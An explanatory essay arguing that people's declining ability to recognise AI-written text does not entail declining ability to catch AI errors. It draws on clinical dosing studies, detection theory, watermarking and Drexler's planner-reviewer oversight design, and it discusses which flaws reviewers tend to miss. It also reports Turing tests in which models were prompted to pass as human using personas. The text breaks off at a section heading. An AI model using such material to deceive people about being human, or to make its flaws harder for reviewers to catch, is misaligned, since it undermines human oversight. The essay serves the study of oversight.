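# Why declining detection of AI authorship does not imply declining detection of AI errors

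## Judging who wrote a text and judging whether it is right

Authorship detection is judging whether a person or an AI system produced a given text, image or recording. Error detection is judging whether the content is false, does not work, or would cause harm if someone acted on it. In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found that people's accuracy at authorship detection mostly clustered around chance. Some writers take results like these as a sign that people are also losing the ability to oversee AI systems by checking what they produce and stopping what is wrong. Whether that follows depends on how the two abilities are connected.

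A treatment plan shows the difference between judging who wrote a text and judging whether it is right. For *Large language models management of complex medication regimens* (2025), Chase, Most and colleagues had four language models write medication plans for intensive care patients in late 2023. For one patient with raised pressure inside the skull, one model recommended a single 250 mL dose of 23.4% saline. Doctors use that solution in this emergency, but they typically give 30 mL. The plan would have put nearly 60 grams of salt into the patient's vein, when about 7 grams is usual.

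A language model wrote the plan, but a reader could easily miss that because the drug suits the condition and the line looks like an order a doctor might sign. The plan is also wrong, and the reader needs to know the usual dose to see the mistake. Knowing the dose does not help much in identifying the author, because a tired doctor can also write 250 instead of 30. The seven pharmacists who reviewed these plans knew that language models had written them, but they still had to check each drug to find the mistakes. They would have continued 55% to 67% of the drugs, depending on the model. They also disagreed with one another. For GPT-3.5, at least one pharmacist saw a life-threatening recommendation in each of the seven test cases, but the pharmacists reported one in only 19 of their 49 individual verdicts.

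Crossing the two questions gives four kinds of item: human or AI, sound or flawed. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, had all four in one set of documents. They took 70 questions that clinicians had sent to the drug information centre of Hannover Medical School in 2023, and compared the answers of the centre's physicians with answers from ChatGPT 3.5. The most experienced of their three evaluators, a clinical pharmacologist, sorted the answers like this:

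| | No wrong fact found | Wrong fact found |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' answers | 58 | 12 |
| ChatGPT's answers | 31 | 39 |

One flawed AI answer described Actrapid, an insulin, as a painkiller. One flawed human answer left out the added risk of bleeding when a patient takes aspirin with the anticoagulant tinzaparin. The intensive-care study provides an example of sound AI text, in which GPT-4 identified a mention of reduced oral intake in a patient's history and recommended fluids for the dehydration. The doctor's ordinary order for 30 mL of saline is an example of sound human text.

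A rule of rejecting whatever the machine wrote would have thrown out 31 answers in which the pharmacologist found nothing wrong, and let through 12 in which he found something. The rule would have been easy to apply, too. All three evaluators recognised ChatGPT's answers 99% to 100% of the time, although the study was meant to be blind. On errors they agreed poorly, and flagged anywhere from 23 to 39 of the same 70 AI answers. (Since they knew in effect which answers came from the chatbot, the counts may be somewhat hard on it.)

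Knowing that a person wrote a text doesn't ensure that its errors will be caught, even when many people read it. In 1994 the journalist Betsy Lehman was having chemotherapy at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston. According to Time's *The Disturbing Case of the Cure That Killed the Patient*, a physician apparently wrote down the total for all four days of treatment as her daily dose. The staff had no doubt that a person had written the order, but the Roanoke Times reported that at least a dozen doctors, nurses and pharmacists overlooked the mistake for four days, and Lehman died.

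Experiments that ask readers to sort items into "real" and "fake" conflate who wrote an item with whether it is true. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) gives the example of a machine's paraphrase of a true news story, which is AI-written but not misinformation. Readers in that study therefore rated origin and truth on separate scales.

### From unrecognisable text to failing oversight

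The inference that oversight of AI weakens as people get worse at recognising its writing has some basis. When machine text was easy to recognise, its mistakes were a large part of what gave it away. *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes et al., 2021) includes a GPT-3 continuation of a news item about an Apple car, in which Apple develops a Lincoln Navigator and then hires Burberry's head of product design to run the integration of software and hardware. A reader who notices the Navigator mistake both catches an error and recognises a machine. Newer models make fewer mistakes of that sort, so the reader notices one less often. The errors that remain are presumably the ones this reader misses, and they matter more because people give newer models more serious work. On this argument, both tasks require a discerning reader, and the scores for recognising authorship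 show that discernment is no longer enough, so oversight must be weakening too.

Several papers have moved from readers' failure to recognize AI text to concerns about its errors or harms. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) did so mildly, concluding that the safe deployment of text generators needed research because untrained evaluators failed to pick out machine text. Dou and colleagues went further in their abstract, moving from readers who cannot tell GPT-3 from a person to errors that grow "ever subtler and harder to spot". They then trained crowd workers to mark problems in human and machine paragraphs, and the workers marked more than 41,000, which suggests that people can find many problems when asked to look. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) makes the boldest claim, that readers are close to chance at telling AI text from human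 text and, "as a result", can no longer reliably identify phishing emails and fabricated legal documents by themselves. But a phishing email is dangerous because of what it asks for, and an employee who checks the sender's address and telephones the bank will catch it whether a criminal or a language model wrote it.

The inference needs a further premise that when people get worse at recognising the output of a new model generation (the models released at about the same time and level of capability), they also get worse at catching its errors. There is some reason to believe this. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, reports that crowd workers tend to judge such text by its form more than its content. Readers who judge by polish alone will do badly at both tasks once every text is polished. It is unclear how far this applies to a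 pharmacist with a dosing table.

The appeal to a discerning reader doesn't establish that the two detection rates fall together. Even if the same people are good at both tasks, that shows only a correlation across readers, at one time and on one set of texts. The inference needs a correlation across model generations, with the readers held fixed. Good spellers may tend to be good at arithmetic, but a harder spelling test lowers everyone's spelling score without changing their arithmetic scores. The laws of probability don't require the two detection rates to move together, so the premise that they do needs its own evidence.

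Oversight could be weakening for other reasons. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that reviewers lose their skill because the AI system now does the work they would have practised on, and that they come to trust a system that is usually right. It cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots erred about 55% of the time even though they had the information that would have exposed the fault in front of them. These arguments are about detecting errors, and they would apply equally if every AI output were labelled as AI-generated.

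### Hits, false alarms and the meaning of 52%

A single percentage of correct answers describes either ability poorly. Suppose a reviewer checks a set of plans, some flawed and some sound. The catch rate, which psychologists call the hit rate, is the share of flawed plans that the reviewer flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound plans that the reviewer flags. In authorship detection, the hit rate is the share of AI texts that the reader calls AI, and the false-alarm rate is the share of human texts that the reader calls AI.

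Two authorship experiments show why one needs both. In one that Ramos includes, 63 university lecturers judged excerpts in the style of German academic theses. In the other, by Kaur and colleagues, which *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* summarises, 49 health professionals judged replies to patients' messages, ten from GPT-3.5 and ten from doctors. Scaled to 100 texts of each kind, the answers were:

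| | AI texts called "AI" | AI texts called "human" | Human texts called "AI" | Human texts called "human" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecturers | 57 | 43 | 36 | 64 |
| Health professionals | 73 | 27 | 50 | 50 |

The lecturers were right 121 times in 200 and the health professionals 123 times, so their accuracy is nearly the same. Yet the health professionals had a much higher hit rate. They got it by answering "AI" more freely, and the price was that they suspected half of the genuine doctors. A leaning towards one answer, regardless of the item, is response bias. Sensitivity is how well a judge separates the two kinds of item, whatever the leaning. The usual measure of it is

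d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. A judge who cannot separate the two kinds at all has a d′ of 0, and one who gets 84% of each kind right has a d′ of about 2. The pooled figures give roughly 0.5 for the lecturers and 0.6 for the health professionals. The two groups were about equally (and weakly) sensitive, and they leaned in opposite directions. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, found a slight leaning towards "human" like the lecturers' among 214 people who judged 500 texts, half of them AI-written, with about 59% accuracy.

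*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites accuracies of 50% to 52% from six experiments with 4,600 participants and likens them to a coin flip. With equal numbers of AI and human texts, the comparison is right, because accuracy is then the average of the hit rate and the share of human texts that the reader identifies correctly. An accuracy of 52% therefore means that the hit rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by four percentage points, whatever the reader's bias toward either answer.

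When a test contains unequal numbers of human and machine texts, readers who judge them very differently can both score 52%. Loth and colleagues deliberately used news fragments of which about 98% came from machines. In a set of 1,000 texts with that proportion, 980 are by machines and 20 by people. A reader who labels 500 of the machine texts "AI" and all 20 human texts "human" is right 520 times, or 52%. Another reader who labels 520 of the machine texts and all 20 human texts "AI" also scores 52%, with a hit rate of 53% and a false-alarm rate of 100%. Someone who always answers "AI" scores 98%. Loth and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the average ratings of the two kinds of text, which hardly differed.

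Reviewers may well routinely see far more sound plans than flawed ones. If two plans in a hundred are flawed, a reviewer who approves everything is right 98% of the time but catches none of the flawed plans.

### The planner and the reviewer

In at least one family of designs for controlling AI, error detection matters most for plans. Eric Drexler, a researcher at the University of Oxford, calls his version the open agency model, and contrasts it with a single agent that forms its plans internally, perhaps in secret, and then acts on them. In an open agency, generative models receive a goal as a prompt and produce many different proposals. Separate critics help people compare the proposals and choose one. Other systems then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule, while independent monitoring guides revisions. Drexler stresses that the model describes roles,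 and that an arbitrarily capable system could fill any of them. So the planner, the AI system that proposes the plans, may be far better at planning than the person who must approve or reject them before anyone acts.

The reviewer in this arrangement doesn't need to detect authorship, because they already know that the planner wrote the plan. They need to judge whether the plan is good, which is difficult because the planner is useful for writing better plans than the reviewer could. The reviewer may still catch errors, since it takes less skill to see that a saline dose is eight times too large than to compose the whole regimen. Drexler adds that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection. But a reviewer who rejects everything unfamiliar loses the planner's best work, so a test of reviewers must include sound plans that look strange as well as plans in which the experimenter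 has planted errors.

A plan can fail at its goal or reach it unsafely. For the patient with raised pressure in the skull, a plan that doesn't treat the pressure fails. The plan with 250 mL of saline might lower the pressure and still kill the patient, and a reviewer who asked only whether it would work could approve it. Chase and colleagues scored efficacy and safety separately. They measured efficacy by the share of recommended drugs that the pharmacists would continue, and safety by the medication errors the pharmacists found, especially life-threatening ones. Two of the models, Llama-2 and Claude-2, had nearly the same efficacy, at 55.0% and 54.6%, but the pharmacists saw a life-threatening recommendation in 14 of 49 verdicts on Llama-2's plans and in 28 of 49 on Claude-2's. Both models are long obsolete, but the gap is a good reason to score efficacy and safety separately for newer ones.

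Omissions are harder for a reviewer to catch than wrong doses. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark from cases in which primary-care doctors consult specialists, and counted harm from doing nothing as well as from bad advice. According to the summary in *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), the recommendations of 20 language models and four clinical AI tools carried a potential for severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. A wrong dose is on the page to be checked, but to notice a missing treatment, the reviewer has to work out what the plan should have contained, which is a good part of writing one.

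## Why one detection rate does not fix the other

To work out how well anyone could detect AI authorship, Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, considers a reader who knows exactly how often people would write each possible text and how often an AI system would. If half the texts come from each source, this reader does best by naming the source that writes the given text more often. The reader will still sometimes be wrong, because people and the system can write some of the same texts.

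Suppose that treatment plans can open in only three ways, and that the reader sees nothing but the opening:

| | Diagnosis first | Drug first | Warning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per 100 human plans | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Per 100 AI plans | 20 | 30 | 50 |

The reader answers "human" when a plan opens with the diagnosis and "AI" when it opens with a warning, and gets 100 of these 140 plans right. On the 60 that open with the drug, the reader can only guess, and gets 30 right. The total is 130 out of 200, or 65%, which is the best anyone who sees only the openings can expect to do.

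The total variation distance, or TV, measures how far apart two distributions are. To compute it, take the difference between the two shares for each kind of text, ignore the signs, add the differences up and halve the sum. Here that gives ½ × (0.30 + 0 + 0.30) = 0.30. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) also defines it as the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. People open with the diagnosis 50% of the time and the system 20%, and no event has a wider gap than that. Identical distributions have a TV of 0, and distributions with no text in common have a TV of 1. With equal numbers of each kind,

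best possible accuracy = ½ + TV/2.

With equal numbers of AI and human texts, accuracy is ½ + (hit rate − false-alarm rate)/2. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate are the probabilities that the reader answers "AI" under the two text distributions, so they can't differ by more than the total variation distance (TV) between those distributions. The ideal reader reaches that limit by answering "AI" to exactly the texts that the system writes more often than people do.

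A real reader's score gives only a lower bound on the distance. A score of 52% means that TV is at least 0.04, but it could be far larger. In *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), AI models judged some 36,000 documents. One of the models, Gemini 4 Carbon, flagged 97% of the fully AI-written texts and 0.01% of the English human ones, so the distance between those two collections is at least about 0.97. If the texts on which people score near chance are similar to these, people are missing real differences.

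### A second pair of distributions

The same formula applies to error detection, but with different distributions. A reviewer has to separate sound AI plans from flawed ones, so the best possible accuracy depends on the distance between those two distributions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) sets up a problem of this form, in which a classifier has to label each response in a half-and-half mixture of valid responses and errors.

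Suppose 20 of the 100 AI plans in the toy case are flawed. If the flawed plans are spread evenly across the openings, they make up 4 of the 20 plans that open with the diagnosis, 6 of the 30 that open with the drug, and 10 of the 50 that open with a warning. Sound and flawed plans then open in the same proportions, so the TV between them is 0 and the opening is useless for finding errors. But the 20 flawed plans could also be the 20 that open with the diagnosis. The TV between sound and flawed plans is then 1, and a reviewer who knows this can identify every flawed plan without a false alarm. The TV between human and AI plans is 0.30 in both cases.

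In general, the AI texts are a mixture:

AI texts = (share sound) × (sound AI texts) + (share flawed) × (flawed AI texts).

Authorship detection depends on how the whole mixture of AI text compares with human writing, while error detection depends on how that mixture divides into correct and incorrect text. The same mixture can divide in many ways.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a related limit for detectors that give each text a suspicion score instead of a yes or no. Their measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human text, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The limit is

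AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

The proof starts from the same cap as before. At any threshold for calling a text AI, the hit rate is at most the false-alarm rate plus TV, and never more than 1. The AUROC is the area under the curve of hit rate against false-alarm rate, drawn in a square with sides of length 1. The cap keeps this curve on or below a line that starts at height TV, climbs at 45 degrees to the top of the square and then runs flat. The line cuts off a triangle in the upper left corner with two sides of length 1 − TV, so the AUROC is at most the remaining area, 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which is the bound.

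The bound is 0.68 at a TV of 0.2. In the toy case, where the TV is 0.30, the bound is 0.755, while the ideal reader of openings gets 0.695. But Sadasivan and colleagues construct pairs of distributions for which some detector reaches the bound, so no tighter bound based on TV alone is possible.

The theorem covers every detector and any two distributions, so it applies to sound and flawed AI plans as well as to human and AI texts, but each pair has its own TV. To argue that authorship detection will get harder, Sadasivan and colleagues also assume that more advanced models write text closer to human text. They tested this on four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, and the estimated TV between its output and a collection of web text shrank as the model grew. The estimate was crude. There are far too many possible texts to count directly, so they sorted the model's vocabulary into five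 groups and compared sequences of groups. Even if the trend holds for every later model, it lowers the upper limit only for authorship detection.

The bound is also for judgements of one text at a time. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, point out that someone who suspects a social media account of being a bot can read many of its posts. If the posts are independent and the two sources differ at all, the distance between the sources grows with each post and approaches 1 exponentially fast. In the toy case, seeing two plans from the same source raises the distance from 0.30 to 0.39, and a reader can then be right 69.5% of the time. Sadasivan and colleagues reply that the sentences of a document are often correlated, and that a teacher can hardly ask a student for several essays per assignment.

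Whoever is right about essays, having more texts doesn't help in the same way with detecting errors. All the plans from one planner have the same author, so each adds evidence about who that is. But some plans are sound and others flawed, so having many of last month's plans doesn't show whether today's has the right dose.

### Perfect imitation

The two abilities would be linked if, for every task, an AI system's outputs had exactly the same distribution as human outputs. If 3% of doctors would write a certain plan for a certain patient, the system would write it 3% of the time. No one could then detect AI authorship better than chance. Call a review rule fixed if its chance of flagging a text depends only on the task and the text, not on who the reviewer believes wrote it. Any fixed rule would have the same catch rate and the same false-alarm rate on the system's work as on human work.

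The proof is short. Whether a text y is flawed as an answer to a task t depends on t and y, and the author doesn't come into it. Write p(t) for how often task t comes up, H(y|t) for the probability that a person answers it with y, and f(t, y) for the chance that the reviewer flags the answer. On human work,

catch rate = Σ p(t) H(y|t) f(t, y) / Σ p(t) H(y|t),

where both sums run over the flawed pairs of task and text. For the AI system, put its own probabilities A(y|t) in place of H(y|t). By the premise the two are equal for every task and text, so every term in both sums stays the same, and so does the catch rate. Sums over the sound pairs give the false-alarm rate in the same way.

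If a machine imitated people so perfectly that nobody could tell its work from theirs, people would therefore catch its errors as often as they catch errors in human work. That rate may be low, as the overdose at Dana-Farber showed, but it would be no lower than before, even though people could no longer detect authorship.

The words "for every task" matter because a system could take real doctors' plans and assign them to the wrong patients. A reader who saw only the plans couldn't tell them from human work, because doctors wrote them, but most would be wrong for the patients who got them.

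A very close but imperfect imitation guarantees much less. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* gives the general rule that the average result of any fixed test differs between two distributions by at most their TV. So the share of all plans that are both flawed and flagged by a reviewer can differ between the two sources by at most the TV. But the catch rate is a share of only the flawed plans, so it can differ by much more when flawed plans are rare. Suppose 98 of every 100 plans from each source are sound and follow the same distribution. The other two human plans have a mistyped dose, which the reviewer always catches, and the other two AI plans leave out a drug, which the reviewer never notices. The TV is 0.02, so no judge who sees one plan at a time can identify authorship with more than 51% accuracy, yet the catch rate is 100% on human plans and 0% on AI plans.

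*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) proves a related guarantee for a system that learns to act by imitating a person and asks that person when it is unsure. If an event would have been unlikely with the person acting throughout, the proof places an upper limit on its probability with the imitator acting instead. This limits how often a disaster happens but does not establish whether a reviewer would foresee it.

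At a distance of 0.97, present systems are far from imitating people perfectly. Training on human text doesn't ensure human-like errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that the usual training objective would cause a model to make errors even if its training text contained none. A planner that people use because it plans better than they do can't be imitating them perfectly, since plans with the same distribution as people's plans would be no better.

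### Texts that match only in the cues a reader notices

When people score near chance on texts that a machine can separate, the human and AI texts presumably match in whatever those people notice. Schnell notes that a cruder score may lose some of the separation between two sources but cannot create any. Sadasivan and colleagues define a version of TV for detectors with limited computing power, which takes the largest gap only over tests that such a detector could run in reasonable time. One can define a similar version for a human reader by taking the largest gap only over the cues that reader notices. That gap can be 0 while the full TV is close to 1.

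If AI texts match human texts only in the cues a reader notices, that limits the error detection rate much less than if the texts match in every respect. Suppose a reader notices only whether a text is rough (clumsy wording, loose order) or polished, and flags every rough text as flawed. The table covers 100 texts by people and 100 by each of two AI systems, B and C.

| | Flawed, rough | Flawed, polished | Sound, rough | Sound, polished | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
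|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16 | 4 | 24 | 56 | 80% | 30% |
| System B | 8 | 12 | 32 | 48 | 40% | 40% |
| System C | 20 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 100% | 25% |

Every row has 40 rough texts and 60 polished ones, so this reader can do no better than chance at telling either system's texts from human ones. Every row also has 20 flawed texts. Roughness is a decent warning sign of flaws in human work. It doesn't help with system B's work, because the reader flags sound and flawed texts at the same rate. It is a better sign in system C's work than in human work, because all of system C's flawed texts are rough.

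The reader flags 40 texts in each case, so they wouldn't notice the difference from the number of flags. The harm comes from the flawed texts among the 60 that the reader passes. There are four if people wrote the texts, 12 if system B did, and none if system C did.

With 20 flawed texts in every 100, the match in roughness fixes only one weighted sum:

0.2 × catch rate + 0.8 × false-alarm rate = 0.4.

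The three rows all satisfy it, and so does a system whose 20 flawed texts are all polished. For that system, the catch rate is 0% and the false-alarm rate is 50%, so the reader would do better to flag the polished texts. A reader who identifies authorship no better than chance can therefore catch anywhere from 0% to 100% of the flawed texts.

The perfect-imitation result would hold again only if a rough text from the AI system were also as likely to be flawed as a rough text from a person. Style does not guarantee this, because a developer can train a system to write smoothly without making it more accurate. Other cues are safer. For example, when a pharmacist checks a dose against the safe range for a patient, a dose outside that range is an error whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

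### Certain authorship, hidden errors

The reverse case is easier to construct. A watermark is a hidden signal that a developer puts into an AI system's output and that someone with the right key can recognise later. Suppose a model, while writing a plan, comes to 20 places where it would choose with equal probability between two words, such as "raised" and "elevated". With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding words determine each choice instead. A marked plan matches the key in all 20 places, while a person's plan with 20 such choices would do so about one time in a million. Someone with the key can therefore be practically certain that the model wrote the plan, but the plan is as likely as before to give 250 mL of saline instead of 30 mL.

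Real schemes are more complicated, because a model's choices are rarely so evenly balanced. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, which Google uses in its Gemini models. SynthID-Text chooses each token (a word or part of a word) through a small tournament. The model draws several candidates from its usual probabilities and pairs them off. A secret function scores the candidates, and the higher scorer in each pair advances to the next round. With two candidates per match, each token keeps its original probability on average over the secret seeds. If the model would write "250" in 5% of cases, it still does. The detector then computes a text's average score, which tends to be higher for marked text. In a live test on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, users' feedback showed no loss of quality.

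*SoK* (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), a survey of watermarking, measures the damage from a watermark, called distortion, as the largest total variation distance, over all prompts, between marked and unmarked responses to the same prompt. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) describes a scheme that makes this distance zero for a single response. A stronger property is undetectability, which means that without the key, no efficient algorithm can tell the marked system from the unmarked one, however many prompts it tries. Zhao and colleagues point out that an undetectable watermark preserves quality by every measure that can be computed efficiently, because a change in any such measure would reveal the watermark.

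A catch rate is a measure of this kind, provided a computer could in principle reproduce the reviewer's judgement and the check for errors in reasonable time. If the reviewer caught 40% of the flaws in unmarked plans and 30% in marked ones, anyone could recognise the marked system by counting catches, so the mark would be detectable. If the developer of system B adds an undetectable watermark, a reader with the key will therefore identify authorship correctly nearly 100% of the time, up from 50%. That reader's catch rate and false-alarm rate on errors will both stay at 40%, as long as knowing the author doesn't change how they review.

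The watermark makes the distance between human and AI texts large for someone with the key, but it doesn't change the distance between sound and flawed texts. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) adds a guarantee that it is hard to produce a text that passes as marked without copying closely from marked output. A genuine mark of this kind is strong evidence of where a plan came from, but not that the plan is sound, since a plan containing a fatal dose can carry the same mark.

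A response that the model would always give in the same words cannot carry a watermark, and paraphrasing removes many watermarks. Some schemes also permanently shift the model's probabilities, which can add errors. *Mark My Words* (2023) found that such schemes lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions. On a set of programming problems, only some of the schemes that keep the original distribution produced code that passed as many tests as unmarked code. A plain label that reads "written by AI" avoids these problems.

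### Four pairs of trends

Another system, A, writes 100 texts, of which 20 are flawed and rough, 50 are sound and rough, and 30 are sound and polished. Seventy of its texts are rough, compared with 40 in 100 for people, so a reader who takes roughness as a sign of AI is right 65% of the time. Flagging rough texts as flawed gives a catch rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 62.5%, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. The gap is 0 for system B and 75 points for system C.

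If system B replaces system A, authorship detection falls from 65% to 50% and error detection falls sharply. If system C replaces A instead, authorship detection falls by the same amount but error detection improves. Reversing either replacement raises authorship detection back to 65%, but error detection rises when A replaces B and falls when A replaces C.

| Authorship detection | Error detection | In the example | What could produce it |
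|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | A to B | New models stop making the glaring blunders that gave away both the author and the mistake, and subtle errors remain |
| Falls | Rises | A to C | Developers train a model to write more like a person and also to show its calculations, so that reviewers can check them |
| Rises | Falls | C to A | A model acquires a recognisable style, or a watermark, while its plans become too hard for the reviewer to follow |
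| Rises | Rises | B to A | Readers work with one model for months and learn both its turns of phrase and its usual mistakes |

People fear the first row, and a shared cause, such as the disappearance of blunders, could make it the most common. A planner much better than its reviewers might well belong in the third row. Its plans could be easy to recognise because no person would have thought of them, and hard to check for the same reason.

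"Rises" and "falls" in the table refer to sensitivity, since a catch rate can also go up because nervous reviewers flag more of everything.

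## How well people recognise AI authorship, and what has declined

The belief that people are losing the ability to recognise AI text comes largely from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. Brown and colleagues at OpenAI trained models of eight sizes and had them write news articles of about 200 words from the titles and subtitles of 25 real stories. About 80 people per model then judged whether a person or a machine had written each article. Participants were right 76% of the time when tested on the smallest model and 52% on the largest, which has 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

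All eight models date from the same year, so the fall is across model sizes, not over time. Size was not the only factor. To check that readers were paying attention, the study included articles from a deliberately bad model, which worked without context and chose its words more randomly. This model was about as big as the smallest GPT-3 model, but readers were right about its articles 86% of the time.

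In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark and colleagues asked 780 crowd workers to judge whether a human or a machine had written each of five stories, news articles or recipes. Accuracy was about 58% with GPT-2 and 50% with its successor, GPT-3. Other workers first received a short training on GPT-3's writing, through advice about cues, labelled examples, or a human and a machine text to compare. Only the labelled examples improved accuracy significantly, to about 55%.

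The best comparison of later models is in *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026). People and models read short stories about lies, irony and misunderstandings, and explained what a character was thinking or doing. Another 3,824 people each saw one story with two answers, one by a person and one by an AI. The AI answer came from GPT-4 for half of them and from GPT-5 for the other half. Some had to pick out the AI answer and others the human one.

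| Task | Sensitivity (d′) with GPT-4 | Sensitivity (d′) with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the AI answer | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| Pick the human answer | 1.10 | 0.27 |

An unbiased reader with these sensitivities would correctly pick the AI answer about 75% of the time with GPT-4 and 65% with GPT-5. If asked to pick the human answer instead, the reader would be correct about 71% and 55% of the time. Authorship detection therefore fell between these two models. But each pair has one AI answer and one human answer, so identifying either one also identifies the other. With GPT-5, asking for the human answer instead of the AI answer still lowered accuracy by about 10 points, as much as the change from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did when readers were asked for the AI answer.

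Zhao and colleagues used only answers that scored full marks, so that nobody could identify the AI by finding a mistake. They therefore measured a decline only in how well people recognise who wrote correct answers, and could not test whether people would have caught wrong ones.

The fall seems to come partly from readers' old habits. GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, and readers rightly took length as a sign of AI. GPT-5's answers were not longer than people's, but many readers still relied on length and made little use of the denser punctuation and lack of typing errors that now distinguished the model's answers. A simple statistical model using a dozen such features still identified the source 93% of the time, down from 98% with GPT-4. Among readers who had to pick out GPT-5's answer, frequent chatbot users relied on the newer cues and did better.

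Some comparisons of models show no fall in recognition of AI authorship, including two that asked readers about both authorship and truth. Loth and colleagues found no significant difference between six models, from small open ones to GPT-4o. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), readers rated GPT-3.5's text at least as human as GPT-4o's. In both studies, the average ratings were already near the midpoint between "human" and "machine", which left little room for a further fall.

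### The record in 2025 and 2026

The review by Ramos covers only studies from 2025 and 2026, so it can show how well people recognise AI authorship but not whether they are getting worse at it. Scores ranged from 28%, for 20 language instructors who judged translations, to 100%, for two poets who each recognised an AI poem. Ramos did not pool the results because the studies differed too much in design, material and readers.

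The conclusion that most scores are near chance also depends on how uncertainty is calculated. Ramos based the uncertainty of each score on the number of readers and ignored how many texts each one judged. By this method, only 8 of 34 estimates are clearly above 50%, including only 2 of the 24 for text. Two people who rated applications to a physical therapy course identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but their result isn't among the eight because a sample of two is too small to exclude chance. The method has some justification, because many judgements by one reader are weak evidence about other readers. But several of the text studies had fewer than ten readers, and a panel that small can fail this test however accurate its readers are.

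Readers failed less badly in larger studies. In the Hungarian study in the review, 576 readers correctly identified the author of narrative texts 66% of the time. *TURING*, by Kalashnikova and colleagues, covered ten genres and found an accuracy of about 59%. Its readers did better on factual and structured formats than on complex genres, and their accuracy also varied with the model that wrote the text. They hardly improved with practice.

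People also identify AI more accurately when they know they might encounter it. In a small study that Ramos includes, women chatted with a partner who might be an AI system. Those who had been told this beforehand identified their partner correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for the others. Most authorship experiments also tell participants to look for AI, but people who come across AI text in daily life often get no such warning.

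### Turing tests and the effect of a persona

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a hidden partner and decides whether it is a person or a machine. The standard version has three parties. The judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time, and both try to pass as the human. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran 1,023 such games of up to five minutes with students and online workers. They report how often the judge took the machine for the human:

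| System | Short prompt | Prompt with a persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 36% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 38% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | not tested |
| ELIZA (a rule-based program from the 1960s) | 23% (no prompt) | not applicable |

Both prompts told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. The longer one also gave it a character to play, a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. An instruction to pass as human was therefore not enough. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so.

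Most of the rise from GPT-4o's 21% to GPT-4.5's 73% came with the persona. With the same short prompt as GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 reached only 36%, so 15 of the 52 points came with the change of model and 37 with the persona. In an earlier test where judges talked to a single partner, they took GPT-4o with a persona for a human 77% of the time.

The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games, so they were right only 27% of the time, much worse than guessing. They must have noticed some difference between GPT-4.5 and the real people but misinterpreted it, because judges who saw no difference would have been right about half the time. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites an accuracy of 46.6% for poetry, which is also below chance but much closer to it. Jones and Bergen attribute their result to the judges' expectations of AI. Some judges even chose ELIZA as the human because it was sarcastic or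 rude, and they didn't expect that of an AI system.

Jones and Bergen later repeated the test with GPT-5, using the same persona but 15-minute chats. The judges, all online workers, took GPT-5 for the human 59% of the time. Online workers had taken GPT-4.5 for the human in 76% of the earlier, shorter games. The longer chats may have helped the judges, since LLaMa, with the same persona in both tests, also dropped among online workers, from 65% to 56%. GPT-5's lower rate therefore doesn't show that it is a worse imitator than GPT-4.5.

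These scores also don't track how capable a model is. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues had 1,916 people judge captions, conversations and other output from 37 AI systems. A system's ability to pass as human hardly correlated with the usual measures of its performance. Judges answered "human" 67% of the time for conversations in which both sides were Blenderbot, an older chatbot, and 64% of the time for conversations between people. ChatGPT-3.5 was slightly worse than Blenderbot at imitating people, although it is better at most other things.

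In some recent tests, people still recognise chatbots easily. In a pilot for Lancaster University's *Turing text editions*, people on a fictional dating app identified an AI partner in 17 of 18 conversations, although more detailed prompts made them less certain. The pilot had no results yet for conversations between humans, so it is unknown how often participants mistake a human for an AI.

### Readers who do much better than chance

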